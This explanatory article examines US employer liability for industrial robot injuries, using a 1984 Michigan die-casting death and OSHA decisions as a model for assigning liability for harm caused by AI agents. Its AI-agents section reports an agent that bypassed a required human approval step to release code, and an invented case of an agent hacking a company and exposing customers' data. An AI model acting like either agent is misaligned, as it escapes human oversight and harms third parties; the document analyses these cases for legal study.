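# Employer liability for robot injuries as a model for harm caused by AI agents

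## The people and companies involved in a robot accident or an AI agent's error

When an industrial robot injures a worker, several branches of law apply. Safety regulation covers what the employer should have done beforehand, workers' compensation covers lost wages and medical bills, and tort, the law of civil wrongs, covers claims for damages. Much of this law developed around people's tendency to make mistakes near machines and break the rules for using them. Businesses now also use AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps with limited human involvement. These agents also make errors and depart from instructions, sometimes harming people who have no dealings with the business. The employer's legal position after a robot injury is one possible model for deciding who should pay.

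### A death in a Michigan die-casting plant

On Saturday 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator at a Michigan die-casting company entered a robot cell, the guarded space where an industrial robot moves, while the robot was running. The company had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of them with robots. The operator's robot lifted each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a quench tank and fed it to a trim press. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. Nobody saw him go in. He had an air hose, and co-workers thought he meant to clear scrap metal off the floor. But according to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold.

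The back end of a robot swung round and pinned a man against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next machine heard a hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The director of manufacturing freed the man after he had been trapped for about half an hour. He died five days later.

In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) called the employee's death the first publicly documented robot fatality in the United States. All three worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that investigated the death. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a robot. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, a Michigan Court of Appeals case, concerned an earlier accident in January 1979, when a transfer vehicle in a robotic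 storage system crushed Robert Williams, a Ford employee.

The die-casting operator had 15 years of experience in the trade. Three weeks earlier, he had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course, which warned operators never to enter the cell during automatic operation. Co-workers had seen him inside the cell before and had told him to stop.

The guarding consisted of two horizontal rails, the upper one at waist height, and a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. But there was a 32-inch gap between the gate and the die-casting machine and a 19-inch gap at the other end of the rails. A person could walk in without touching the gate, and no other sensor would have detected him. The company had installed the pole for safety, to stop the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed, and nobody had noticed that it left a space where the robot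 could crush someone.

NIOSH described the cause differently in different publications. Its *Fatal Accident Summary Report* concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", while *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, its December 1984 alert to industry, called the death a "preventable fatality". The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), includes what is evidently the same accident in a guide for its inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. The guide lists two possible causes, inadequate perimeter guarding and a badly placed pole, and leaves out the man's disobedience. These accounts are compatible, because he broke a rule that a complete fence would have made much harder to break.

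Most of what the investigators recommended was work for the employer:

- a fence around the whole cell, with interlocked gates, and light curtains or floor sensors as a backup
- no free-standing posts within the robot's reach, and floor markings to show how far it moves
- refresher training for experienced workers as well as new ones
- strict enforcement by supervisors, with discipline for anyone who enters a running cell

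After the death the company put up a six-foot chain-link fence, closed the gaps and removed the pole.

### What each party controls

The robot maker designs the arm and its controller and supplies the instructions. In this case it also taught the safety course. The maker largely decides how the arm behaves when it meets an obstacle. Sanderson and colleagues noted that one American manufacturer had already developed a system that reversed the robot's motion after an unexpected collision.

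An integrator combines the robot with grippers, conveyors, neighbouring machines and guards to make a working cell. It therefore decides where the fence runs and what stands within the arm's reach. Makers and integrators are often separate companies. Courthouse News reported that after a robot crushed the head of Wanda Holbrook, a Michigan worker, her husband sued three robot makers and two companies that he alleged had helped with installation. An employer can also integrate the robot itself, and OSHA then expects it to meet an integrator's requirements. For example, Etherton and Collins (1990) reported in *Working with robots* that the die-casting company had bought the robot second-hand and designed the guards and layout in-house, without the maker's help.

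Once the cell is running, the employer controls its condition, chooses and trains the workers, sets their hours, and disciplines anyone who breaks a rule. (The die-casting plant had been working six days a week, sometimes seven.) The operator controls his own movements and whether he stops the robot before entering the cell.

At some factories, a staffing agency employs the worker and lends him to the company that runs the plant, so the two companies share the employer's role. The agency decides whom to send and what general training he has, but it rarely has a say over fences or interlocks. The Michigan case involved no agency.

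### Three questions after an injury

A workplace robot injury raises three separate legal questions: whether the employer broke a safety rule, who pays the worker or his family, and whether the family can sue anyone. The answers can favor different sides.

Whether the employer broke a safety rule is a matter between the company and the regulator, and any penalty goes to the government rather than the family. Michigan officials had already investigated by the time NIOSH's team arrived, and NIOSH published nothing on whether they cited the company. The American safety standard for robots was still a draft, so an inspector would have had to rely on more general rules. The gaps would have counted against the company, but it could have raised the employee misconduct defence. This requires an employer to show that it had a rule against what the worker did, taught the rule, monitored compliance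 and enforced it.

Payment to the family came under workers' compensation, which provides benefits regardless of fault. However, the Michigan Legislature's *Worker's Disability Compensation Act of 1969* denies benefits to an employee injured through "his intentional and wilful misconduct". An employer might argue that this covers a trained man who walks into a running cell, but the state's courts have read the exception narrowly where an employer tolerates disobedience. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Brackett v. Focus Hope, Inc* (2008) requires a work rule to be "clearly established and consistently enforced" before a breach of it bars compensation. Brackett lost because she had defied a rule that her employer did enforce. The court took its test from a 1930 decision about a man who died in a freight elevator after a fellow employee had cautioned him against using it. The employer in that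 case had to pay because nobody enforced the caution, so it did not count as a rule. The die-casting operator's case looks closer to the elevator case. Co-workers knew that he went into the cell, and NIOSH's investigators did not mention the company ever disciplining him for it, so his dependants would probably have received benefits.

The same Act restricts suits against the company by making compensation the employee's "exclusive remedy against the employer". The present text, amended since 1984, allows one exception, for an employer that specifically intended an injury or knew that one was certain and wilfully disregarded that knowledge, and leaving a gap beside a gate falls far short of that standard.

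The family could have sued the robot maker, but it would have had to prove carelessness. Five months after the death, in *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co* (1984), a forklift case, the Michigan Supreme Court adopted "a pure negligence, risk-utility test" for claims that a product's design is defective. Under this test, a jury weighs the dangers of the design against its usefulness and the available alternatives, and decides whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Because the pole and the gaps were the die-casting company's work, the family would have had to argue mainly that a reasonable maker would not have sold an arm that kept pressing after it hit someone.

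Such claims can succeed. Williams's widow sued Litton, which had designed and built the Ford storage system, and a jury awarded her $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had promised to train its employees and to let them into the system only after a lockout, which means cutting a machine's power and locking it off. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. A maker can end up paying for an accident that it says the employer should have prevented. In the die-casting case, the company that had laid out the dangerous cell was the only party the family could not sue for negligence.

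### Five kinds of liability

Five terms describe how a company can be answerable for an accident. The right-hand column applies each term to the 1984 death.

| Term | Meaning | The 1984 death |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable type of harm. | The company looks careless, but compensation law bars the suit; the maker's carelessness would be hard to prove. |
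| Strict liability | The defendant pays for harm it caused, without proof of carelessness, though some defences may remain. | If Michigan had imposed it on employers, the company would owe damages because its robot killed him. |
| Absolute duty | The defendant must achieve a stated result, and is in breach whenever the result is missing, however careful it was. | If a rule had required a complete enclosure, the company would have broken it on the day it started the robot. |
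| Vicarious liability | An employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful itself. | Probably none: the operator's error harmed only himself, and a robot is not an employee. |
| No-fault compensation | The injured person or the family receives fixed benefits, whoever was to blame. | His dependants would probably receive benefits. |

An absolute duty and strict liability are easy to confuse because taking care is no defence under either. An absolute duty concerns the state of the workplace and can be broken without anyone being injured, whereas strict liability concerns harm, and a company can owe money for it even after meeting every safety rule. Suppose the die-casting company had put up its six-foot fence a month earlier and the operator had climbed over it, as Sanderson and colleagues warned that employees sometimes do. The company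 would have met a duty to enclose the cell, and a regulator would have had no case on that point. Under strict liability, the company would still have had to pay for the harm unless the operator's own conduct gave it a defence. So a law that imposes an absolute duty to fence machines is not, by itself, a precedent for making anyone pay for all the harm a machine causes.

Lawyers often call product liability strict, but the claimant must still show that something was wrong with the product. As the Michigan Supreme Court put it, courts have "never gone so far as to make sellers insurers of their products".

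### AI agents and the parties around them

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials in 2026 to discuss who is legally responsible for AI agents. IMDA's resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), identifies three features that matter for liability. An AI agent operates with little human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. It breaks a goal into steps and changes course when a step fails. It also acts on other systems through tools, such as a web browser or a database connection, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to use. In its older legal sense, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for another, called the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in that sense because the law does not recognise it as a person.

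Several companies usually stand behind one AI agent. Most of them have a rough counterpart in the robot cell.

| Party | What it controls | Counterpart in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training of the AI model, its safety testing and its built-in limits | Robot maker |
| Tool provider | The software through which the AI agent acts, and who may use it | Maker of grippers and other attachments |
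| System provider | The assembly of model and tools into a product, with its standing instructions and approval steps | Integrator |
| Deployer | The tasks, data and permissions that the AI agent gets in the business, and the monitoring of its work | Employer |
| User | The instructions for a particular task, and any approvals along the way | Operator |
| Third party | Almost nothing | A bystander outside the fence |

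One company can fill several of these roles. A deployer that builds its own AI agent is also a system provider, much as the die-casting company was its own integrator.

The match is weakest for the AI agent itself. In Michigan the robot carried out its program and the man broke the rule, but an AI agent can both do the work and break the rule. A member of the IMDA group described an AI agent that had fixed a fault in a company's code and needed approval to release the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The AI agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix anyway. The approval step had the same weakness as the interlocked gate with a 32-inch gap beside it, but this time the machine got around the safeguard. It is not obvious whether the law should treat this as a defect in equipment or as misconduct by something like an employee.

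The injured person's position also differs. The operator's family could turn to a compensation scheme whatever he had done, but a third party who has no contract with an AI agent's deployer or developer has no such scheme. IMDA's group worked through an invented case in which a woman tells her AI agent to book a class that opens at midnight and to ask her before doing anything drastic. The file with her details is offline and she is asleep, so the agent hacks the company that stores the file, exposing other customers' data to identity thieves. Those customers have no contract with her or the agent's provider. To win in negligence, they would have to show who had been careless, and possibly nobody had.

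Most of the group thought that existing law could deal with many such cases, though at considerable cost to claimants. They left open who should bear the loss when every company in the chain has taken sensible precautions and the AI agent still does something harmful that nobody expected. One candidate is the deployer, which chose to use the AI agent and profits from its work, as an employer profits from a robot. This raises the questions of whether deployers should have a strict duty like the one employers have for dangerous machines, and whether it should be a duty to prevent errors, to pay for the harm, or both.

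## How robot safety standards allow for operator error

Robot safety standards are based on the assumption that workers will make mistakes. Before a robot cell goes into use, the companies responsible must work out what people will do in and around it, including things they should not do, and arrange the cell so that a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone. They use a written risk assessment to do this.

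### How a risk assessment works

OSHA's guide for inspectors describes a seven-step method for risk assessment, based on a 2016 report from the American robot industry's trade association. The integrator must ensure that the assessment is complete before the robot cell starts work, ideally with help from the employer and the workers who will use the cell.

1. Define what the cell is for, how far the robot can reach, and what misuse to expect.
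2. List every task that people will do there. This includes programming, cleaning, clearing jams and repairs, and even jobs that have nothing to do with the robot, such as changing a lamp above it.
3. Identify the hazards of each task, such as crushing, electric shock or burns.
4. Estimate each risk from three factors: how severe the injury could be, how often and for how long the worker is in the danger zone, and whether the worker could notice the danger and get clear.
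5. Reduce the risk in a fixed order: safer design first, then guards and interlocks, then warnings and training.
6. Check the measures against the risks, and go back a step if any risk is still too high.
7. Record the result, train the workers, and watch the work to see whether the measures hold up in practice.

A risk assessment should cover jams and repairs because they bring people close to the arm. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan which found that many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming or maintenance rather than normal operation. Even two identical robots need separate assessments, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

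In the Michigan die-casting cell, the task list would have included clearing scrap metal off the floor, which was somebody's regular job. The worst hazard was being crushed between the back of the robot and the steel pole. This could kill a worker, and with the pole behind him he could not easily step clear. Even if people went in only occasionally, the risk would have been hard to rate as low. Under OSHA's method, warnings and training cannot be the main protection against any risk rated medium or higher, so the company would have had to change the layout or close off the cell, however well trained the operator was.

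### Why training comes last

Design comes first because removing a hazard protects everyone. If the pole had been removed, nobody could have been crushed against it, not even a visitor who had never taken the safety course. A fence comes second because it works without anyone having to remember a rule. Training protects a worker only if he remembers it and acts on it every time.

The conditions that lead to mistakes also tend to make training less effective. OSHA describes the most common problem as over-familiarity, where a worker gets so used to a robot that he puts himself in a dangerous position while programming or repairing it. Time pressure is also dangerous, and it often comes from the employer. The Michigan operator walked into a running cell even though he was experienced and newly trained.

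Employers still have to train people, partly because safeguards do little for workers who do not understand them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. Urada jumped over a safety fence to fix a robot, accidentally started it, and was trapped by its arm. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues did not know that and could not free him.

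### Three tests of foreseeable misuse

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The test is whether the act is predictable, so the maker may have to design for an act even if it is entirely the worker's fault.

Reaching in to free a jammed part is the easiest error to foresee, because machines jam and people want to restart them. The Regulation requires makers to prevent jams where they can and, where a jam is still likely, to provide a safe way to clear it, so a warning not to reach in is not enough on its own. Workers should be able to clear a blockage inside a machine without entering it.

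Defeating an interlock to save time is a deliberate breach of the rules, but a predictable one, especially if the interlock stops production several times a shift. The Regulation requires that guards "not be easy to by-pass", which is a lower standard than making a bypass impossible. Guards must also allow essential work, if possible without being removed, which takes away one common reason to bypass them.

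It is harder to say whether climbing a fence on a dare is foreseeable misuse. A maker could argue that the climber was not using the machine at all and that nobody can design for every prank. But Urada climbed a fence to do his job, and a fence high enough to deter workers from climbing it would also deter most people acting on a dare. Someone who climbs such a fence for fun has probably gone beyond foreseeable misuse.

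### The main safeguards

Each of the common safeguards addresses a different mistake.

| Safeguard | How it works | Mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with interlocked gate | The fence keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the robot. | Walking into a running cell |
| Light curtain | A person who breaks a beam of light stops the robot. | Reaching or stepping through an opening that has no gate |
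| Enabling switch | The robot moves only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops it. | Freezing or panicking when the arm moves unexpectedly |
| Reduced speed | The arm moves at no more than 250 mm (10 inches) a second during manual programming. | Sending the arm the wrong way |
| Lockout | The worker cuts the power and locks it off before going in. | A colleague switching the machine back on |
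| Force limits | The robot keeps any contact too weak to injure, often by sensing the contact and stopping. | Leaning into the arm in a shared workspace |

A programmer can easily send a robot's arm the wrong way. If the robot hangs from the ceiling, for example, its left may be the programmer's right. At reduced speed, the programmer has time to move away.

One safeguard cannot replace another. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The dirt had apparently kept the robot stopped, and once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to continue and the arm hit him. Locking out the robot before cleaning the reflector would have prevented the accident.

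Force limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. Under American guidance, companies should keep contact within limits that should avoid pain, and prevent any contact with the face, temples and throat. The guidance has separate limits for a passing bump and for contact that traps someone against a fixed object, as happened in Michigan.

### Who is responsible under ISO 10218 and R15.06

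ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for makers and covers the robot itself, while Part 2 is for integrators and covers the complete cell. Part 1 first came out in 2006 and Part 2 in 2011, as Marco van der Hoeven notes in *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*, and the current editions date from 2025.

The American standard, R15.06, adopts both parts and adds a third for users, meaning the employers that run robot cells. ISO's standards have no detailed rules for users, so American and Canadian experts wrote their own. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), Part 3 covers operating procedures, risk management and ongoing safety practices, because the danger often comes from how a company uses, rearranges or maintains a robot. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives the approval dates as 21 August 2025 for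 Parts 1 and 2 and 7 October 2025 for Part 3.

OSHA lists R15.06 among documents that offer guidance but "are NOT OSHA regulations", although it can serve as evidence when OSHA cites an employer. The lockout rule, by contrast, is a binding federal regulation. An employer can make R15.06 binding on its integrator by contract, and OSHA recommends doing so and then checking that the finished cell complies.

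After that, the employer has to keep the cell safe, which includes checking that nobody has changed the robot's safety settings since the last inspection. OSHA suggests doing this quickly by comparing checksums, which are numbers that a computer calculates from the settings and that change if the settings do.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation is law and applies directly in every EU member state from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive with the same definition of foreseeable misuse and the same order of controls remains in force. Machines that reached the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

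The Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, and lets member states set their own rules to protect workers who use machines. But an employer that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so a European company that designed its own cell, as the Michigan company did, would probably have a manufacturer's duties. The same applies to a company that makes a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that increases the danger enough to require new safety controls or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

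If a machine complies with a standard on the EU's official list, regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, reported that the European Commission was preparing the first list under the new Regulation and expected to publish it before the end of 2026. Compliance with ISO 10218 will create this presumption only if the standard's European version is on the list.

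The Regulation also has new rules for machines that learn or adapt. Control systems must keep these machines within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Safety software must record data about its decisions, and companies must keep that data for a year. An outside body must assess any part that uses machine learning to perform a safety function and can change its behaviour. Because these rules deal with mistakes by the machine, they are closer to the problem of AI agents than the rules on fences are. However, the Regulation defines machinery by its moving parts, so it does not cover an AI agent that works only on a company's computer systems.

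*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, reports that an amendment moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements. EUROGIP still gives January 2027 as the starting date for the Regulation itself.

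### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over the system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator protects the technology by taking the blame.

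One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off backup pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

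Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Elish pointed out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot is not at fault under the certification rules, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

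Elish was writing about public blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. She also did not think people always blame the operator. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Her cases illustrate the pattern well, but they cannot show how common it is.

Some accounts of the Michigan death fit the pattern. Posch wrote that the operator "decided to cross the safety rail", and OSHA's *Robotics* web page records only that he entered the robot's working range and was pinned. Neither mentions the gaps that let him walk in. (Posch does go on to argue that robots need to be safe for people who ignore the rules.)

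Elish complained that autopilot certification covers the software but not how the pilot and the software work together. Robot standards go some way towards correcting this. A robot risk assessment covers how the worker and the robot work together, task by task, and the European Union's rules require control systems to be designed so that "reasonably foreseeable human errors" do not create danger. After an accident, an investigator can check whether the assessment included what the worker did, and how the company dealt with it.

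Robot safety standards do not determine who is to blame after an accident, and they still leave some risks to the worker. When design and guarding cannot remove a risk, the maker warns about it and the employer trains workers to deal with it, which leaves the person nearest the robot as the last safeguard.

Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which the driver would approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. An employee who approves an AI agent's work step by step is in much the same position. Each approval makes the employee look responsible, whether or not they had enough time and information to judge the step.

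## How US regulators assign fault when a worker breaks a safety rule

When a worker breaks a safety rule and gets hurt, OSHA can cite the employer but cannot fine the worker. The worker's disobedience can still help the employer, either by leaving OSHA unable to prove part of its case or by giving the employer a defence. Contested cases often depend on what the company knew about the behaviour and what it had done to stop it.

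An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. If it does, an administrative law judge hears the case at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of OSHA. The commissioners may review the judge's decision, and the losing side can then appeal to a federal appeals court. Some states, including Michigan, run their own programmes, which must protect workers at least as well as the federal one.

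### What OSHA must prove

OSHA can cite an employer under a specific standard or under the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015), OSHA must prove each element below on the balance of probabilities.

| Question | Specific standard | General duty clause |
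|---|---|---|
| Did a duty exist? | The standard applied to the work. | A workplace condition was a hazard, and the employer or its industry recognised it. |
| Did the employer breach it? | The employer did not do what the standard requires. | The employer could feasibly have removed the hazard or materially reduced it. |
| Were workers in danger? | Workers had access to the condition. | The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. |
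| Did the employer know? | It knew of the condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence. | The same. |

In the general duty clause, "likely" refers to how bad the injury would be if an accident happened, so OSHA does not have to show that an accident was probable. OSHRC once found this element met even though workers had only a small chance of catching hepatitis B and most people who catch it recover. But a danger that would arise only through a freakish chain of events does not count as a hazard.

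### Why robot cases rest on lockout and guarding

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors mostly use two general ones. The lockout standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance. The guarding standard, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect workers from a machine's moving parts. Together they cover most of the ways a robot can hurt someone. *An OSHA View on Robot Safety* (Price and Marcinko, 2022) reports 1,878 lockout citations and 1,279 guarding citations for machines of all kinds in fiscal year 2021.

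The lockout standard does not cover normal production, but it covers servicing during production if a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into the danger zone. Minor tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production are exempt, as long as the employer protects the worker effectively in some other way.

A mechanic who relies only on an interlocked gate has not met the lockout standard, because the gate interrupts the robot's control circuit but leaves its power connected. Price and Marcinko, both of OSHA, had heard employers object that locking out a robot cell means a long restart or the loss of the robot's programming. They replied that a well-designed system should restart fairly quickly and that backup batteries preserve its memory.

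Sometimes a mechanic has to switch the machine back on to test a repair. The employer must first make sure that everyone is out of the way or in a safe position.

The general duty clause applies to hazards that no specific standard adequately covers. If a robot industry standard such as R15.06 warns of a hazard, OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognises the hazard, even if the employer had never heard of it. OSHA can instead show that the employer itself knew of the hazard, for example from earlier accidents or employees' complaints. If the industry standard also recommends a remedy, that is evidence that the remedy is feasible.

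OSHA rarely cites employers under the general duty clause for robot hazards. Price and Marcinko found only two general duty citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot industry standards, both after deaths. One worker was in a machine's automated path, and a robot pinned the other against a guardrail. The number is small partly because an employer that complies with a specific standard has usually met its general duty for that hazard too, unless it knew the standard was inadequate.

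The general duty clause is also harder to use because OSHA has to define the hazard itself. In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Rolly Marine Service Company*, a shipyard foreman was flattening a boat propeller in a hydraulic press when it threw a metal bar into his abdomen, and he died. OSHA cited the shipyard under both the general duty clause and the guarding standard, and the judge threw out both items. He noted that OSHA had alleged a "struck-by hazard" under the general duty clause without identifying what would strike workers.

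### Mayflower: a loose control on a power press

Some specific standards relieve OSHA of having to prove a hazard. The leading example here is the Sixth Circuit's *Mayflower Vehicle System, Inc. v. Chao* (2003), about a power press at an Ohio truck-parts plant. The press ran only when the operator pushed two buttons at once, which was meant to keep both hands away from the closing dies. The buttons were on a movable stand, but OSHA's standard for power presses requires employers to fix such controls in place so that only a supervisor or safety engineer can move them.

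In June 1999 an employee lost part of his left hand in an accident at the plant. Mayflower claimed that he had tested positive for cocaine afterwards, and it wanted to argue that his misconduct had caused the accident. But a team leader testified that nobody had ever bolted the stand down and that, before the accident, there had been nowhere to bolt it.

The administrative law judge found a violation but considered it trivial because an employee could just as easily have moved the stand further from the press. The commissioners instead classed it as serious and imposed a $2,000 penalty.

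On appeal, Mayflower argued that OSHA had to show that someone had actually used the press in a dangerous way. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument because the standard presumes that a loose control is hazardous. OSHA only had to show that the control was loose and that employees worked with the press. There was also evidence of real danger, since an inspector had worked out that an operator could run the press with one hand and one knee on the stand, leaving the other hand free to reach inside. The cocaine allegation was irrelevant because the violation was the loose stand, whatever had caused the accident.

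The opinion is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent, and its reasoning does not apply to every standard. Under the general guarding standard, OSHA must still prove that a hazard existed and that workers could be expected to come near it. A worker's disobedience can therefore matter in a guarding case in a way it could not in Mayflower.

### Donghee: a manager hurt by a machine he chose to watch

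*Secretary of Labor v. Donghee Alabama, LLC*, a November 2023 decision by an OSHRC judge, deals with both standards that matter most for robots. Donghee makes plastic fuel tanks for cars. In January 2019 one of its production managers, Woong Gi Park, went inside the cage around an automatic moulding machine to watch it run and find out why tanks were not sealing properly. Company policy required him to switch the machine to manual and operate it with a handheld control. He left it in automatic, and a moving part broke his foot.

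Park had filled in a safety form before going in. He wrote that he would deal with the hazards through "communication", which in practice meant posting a colleague at the emergency stop button. The safety manager signed the form. After the accident, Donghee gave Park a verbal and a written warning for breaking its lockout policy.

The judge, Sharon Calhoun, upheld the lockout citation anyway. Park was investigating a fault, which counted as servicing, and he was not in a safe position. The safety manager had approved his entry, so the company knew about it. The penalty for this item was $13,127.

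The guarding citations concerned machines that tested the finished tanks. Two of the machines had light curtains that had been partly or wholly broken for months. Donghee had put tape on the floor and told some employees to stand behind it while the machines ran. It argued that anyone who did this would never be in danger. Calhoun held that an employer cannot rely on careful behaviour in place of a physical guard, because a tired or distracted worker may put a hand in the machine. In any case, many employees did not know what the tape was for, or forgot to stand behind it.

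A maintenance manager had deliberately disabled the safety scanner on another machine two or three years before the inspection, because false alarms were slowing production. When employees refused to use machines they considered unsafe, a manager brought in temporary workers to do the job. Calhoun called this "particularly offensive". She found the violation wilful and imposed a penalty of $112,515 for this machine and a similar one, bringing the total to $135,019. All the light curtains and scanners were working the day after OSHA's first visit.

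Donghee also tried to show that the machine with the disabled scanner was harmless. It submitted videos in which the machine's springs pressed on a banana and a pencil and did little damage. Calhoun was not persuaded, partly because neither object had touched the swinging metal plate that OSHA was concerned about.

### Riverdale: an employer that won

The same judge reached a different result in OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Riverdale Mills Corporation*. Riverdale coats wire mesh on a production line more than 200 feet long. In April 2019 some mesh drifted off course. The lead operator sat on a catwalk, put his leg through the railings and pushed the moving mesh with his foot. A second operator then opened a gate marked with a warning not to enter while the machine was running, and grabbed the mesh by hand. The rollers pulled in his arm, broke it and stripped off the skin up to his bicep.

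OSHA cited Riverdale under the lockout standard for both men's actions. Calhoun dismissed those items for two reasons. The men were straightening the product rather than servicing the machine. And even if they had been servicing it, the standard would have applied only if Riverdale had required them to bypass a guard or reach into the danger zone. Riverdale had given its workers five approved ways to straighten the mesh, and none involved either.

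The injured man testified that the gate was usually open and that operators often reached in. Four other witnesses said it stayed shut. Calhoun believed the four, partly because two of them no longer worked for Riverdale and freely admitted breaking other rules.

OSHA also brought a guarding charge, but only over the lead operator's use of his foot. Calhoun called that "an intentional, idiosyncratic act contrary to Riverdale's safety rules" and found it was not reasonably predictable. The operator's foot had also been about 18 inches from the nearest roller.

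Although Riverdale won part of its case, it had to pay $8,525 for not inspecting its lockout procedures annually and another $8,525 for not training a worker about chemicals.

Physical barriers explain much of the difference between the two guarding decisions. At Donghee nothing stood between the workers and the moving parts, so an ordinary lapse of attention could injure someone, whereas a worker at Riverdale had to make an effort to get past a railing. The commissioners reasoned similarly in a case that Donghee cited without success, where they found that an operator's injury was not reasonably predictable because he had intentionally bypassed an existing guard.

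Neither of Calhoun's decisions binds other judges, because the commissioners did not review them. A different judge might have been harder on Riverdale, because the lead operator learned the foot trick by watching the production lead who trained him, and a shortcut passed on this way is arguably predictable.

### Whose knowledge counts

OSHRC and the courts generally impute a supervisor's knowledge to the employer, meaning that they treat it as the company's own. They do not do this with an ordinary co-worker's knowledge. The Congressional Research Service describes a supervisor as anyone to whom the employer has given authority over other employees, even temporarily. In the Michigan die-casting case, NIOSH found that co-workers had seen the operator in the running cell before. To establish the employer's knowledge this way, a regulator would still have needed to show that a supervisor had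 also seen him there or could have found out.

To prove that an employer knew of a violation, OSHA has to show only that a supervisor knew the physical facts, not that the supervisor knew they broke the law. OSHA can also succeed by showing that a reasonably diligent employer would have discovered the problem, which is easier if the problem was in plain view or had lasted a long time. In one construction case, employees worked on a steel frame without fall protection for about two weeks, and anyone on the site could have seen them. The commissioners and the Sixth Circuit held that the employer could have known.

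Treating a supervisor's knowledge as the company's is harder to justify when the supervisor is the one who breaks the safety rule. Supervisors know what they themselves are doing, so if that knowledge always counted, OSHA would automatically prove the company's knowledge whenever a supervisor broke a rule. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, therefore does not attribute a supervisor's knowledge of his own violation to the company unless the violation was foreseeable. It treats the violation as unforeseeable if the company had adequate safety policies, training and discipline.

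To use the employee misconduct defence, employers normally have to prove that they had a sound safety programme. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, OSHA has to prove that the programme was inadequate, because the employer's knowledge of the violation is part of OSHA's own case.

In Donghee, OSHRC's judge noted that when OSHA relies on a supervisor's own misconduct, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, also asks whether that misconduct was foreseeable. Park was a manager, so his knowledge of his own actions might not have been enough. OSHA did not need to rely on that knowledge, because the safety manager had signed Park's form.

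The production lead had invented the foot trick and had seen the lead operator use it. If he had authority over the lead operator, that knowledge could have counted against Riverdale. Calhoun dismissed the charges on other grounds, so she did not have to decide whether it did.

### The employee misconduct defence

If OSHA proves its case, the employer can still win by proving that the worker's misconduct was unpreventable. It has to prove all four parts of this defence on the balance of probabilities: that it had a safety rule, communicated it to workers, monitored compliance and enforced the rule. The Sixth Circuit quoted an earlier decision requiring proof that a safety programme works "in practice as well as in theory".

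The usual evidence that an employer had a safety rule is a written procedure or manual. Donghee's lockout manual prohibited anyone from entering machinery in automatic mode, and the judge accepted that as some evidence of a rule. Mayflower had no established rule about its control stand. Employees testified that bolting it down was the operator's job, although operators could not always do so.

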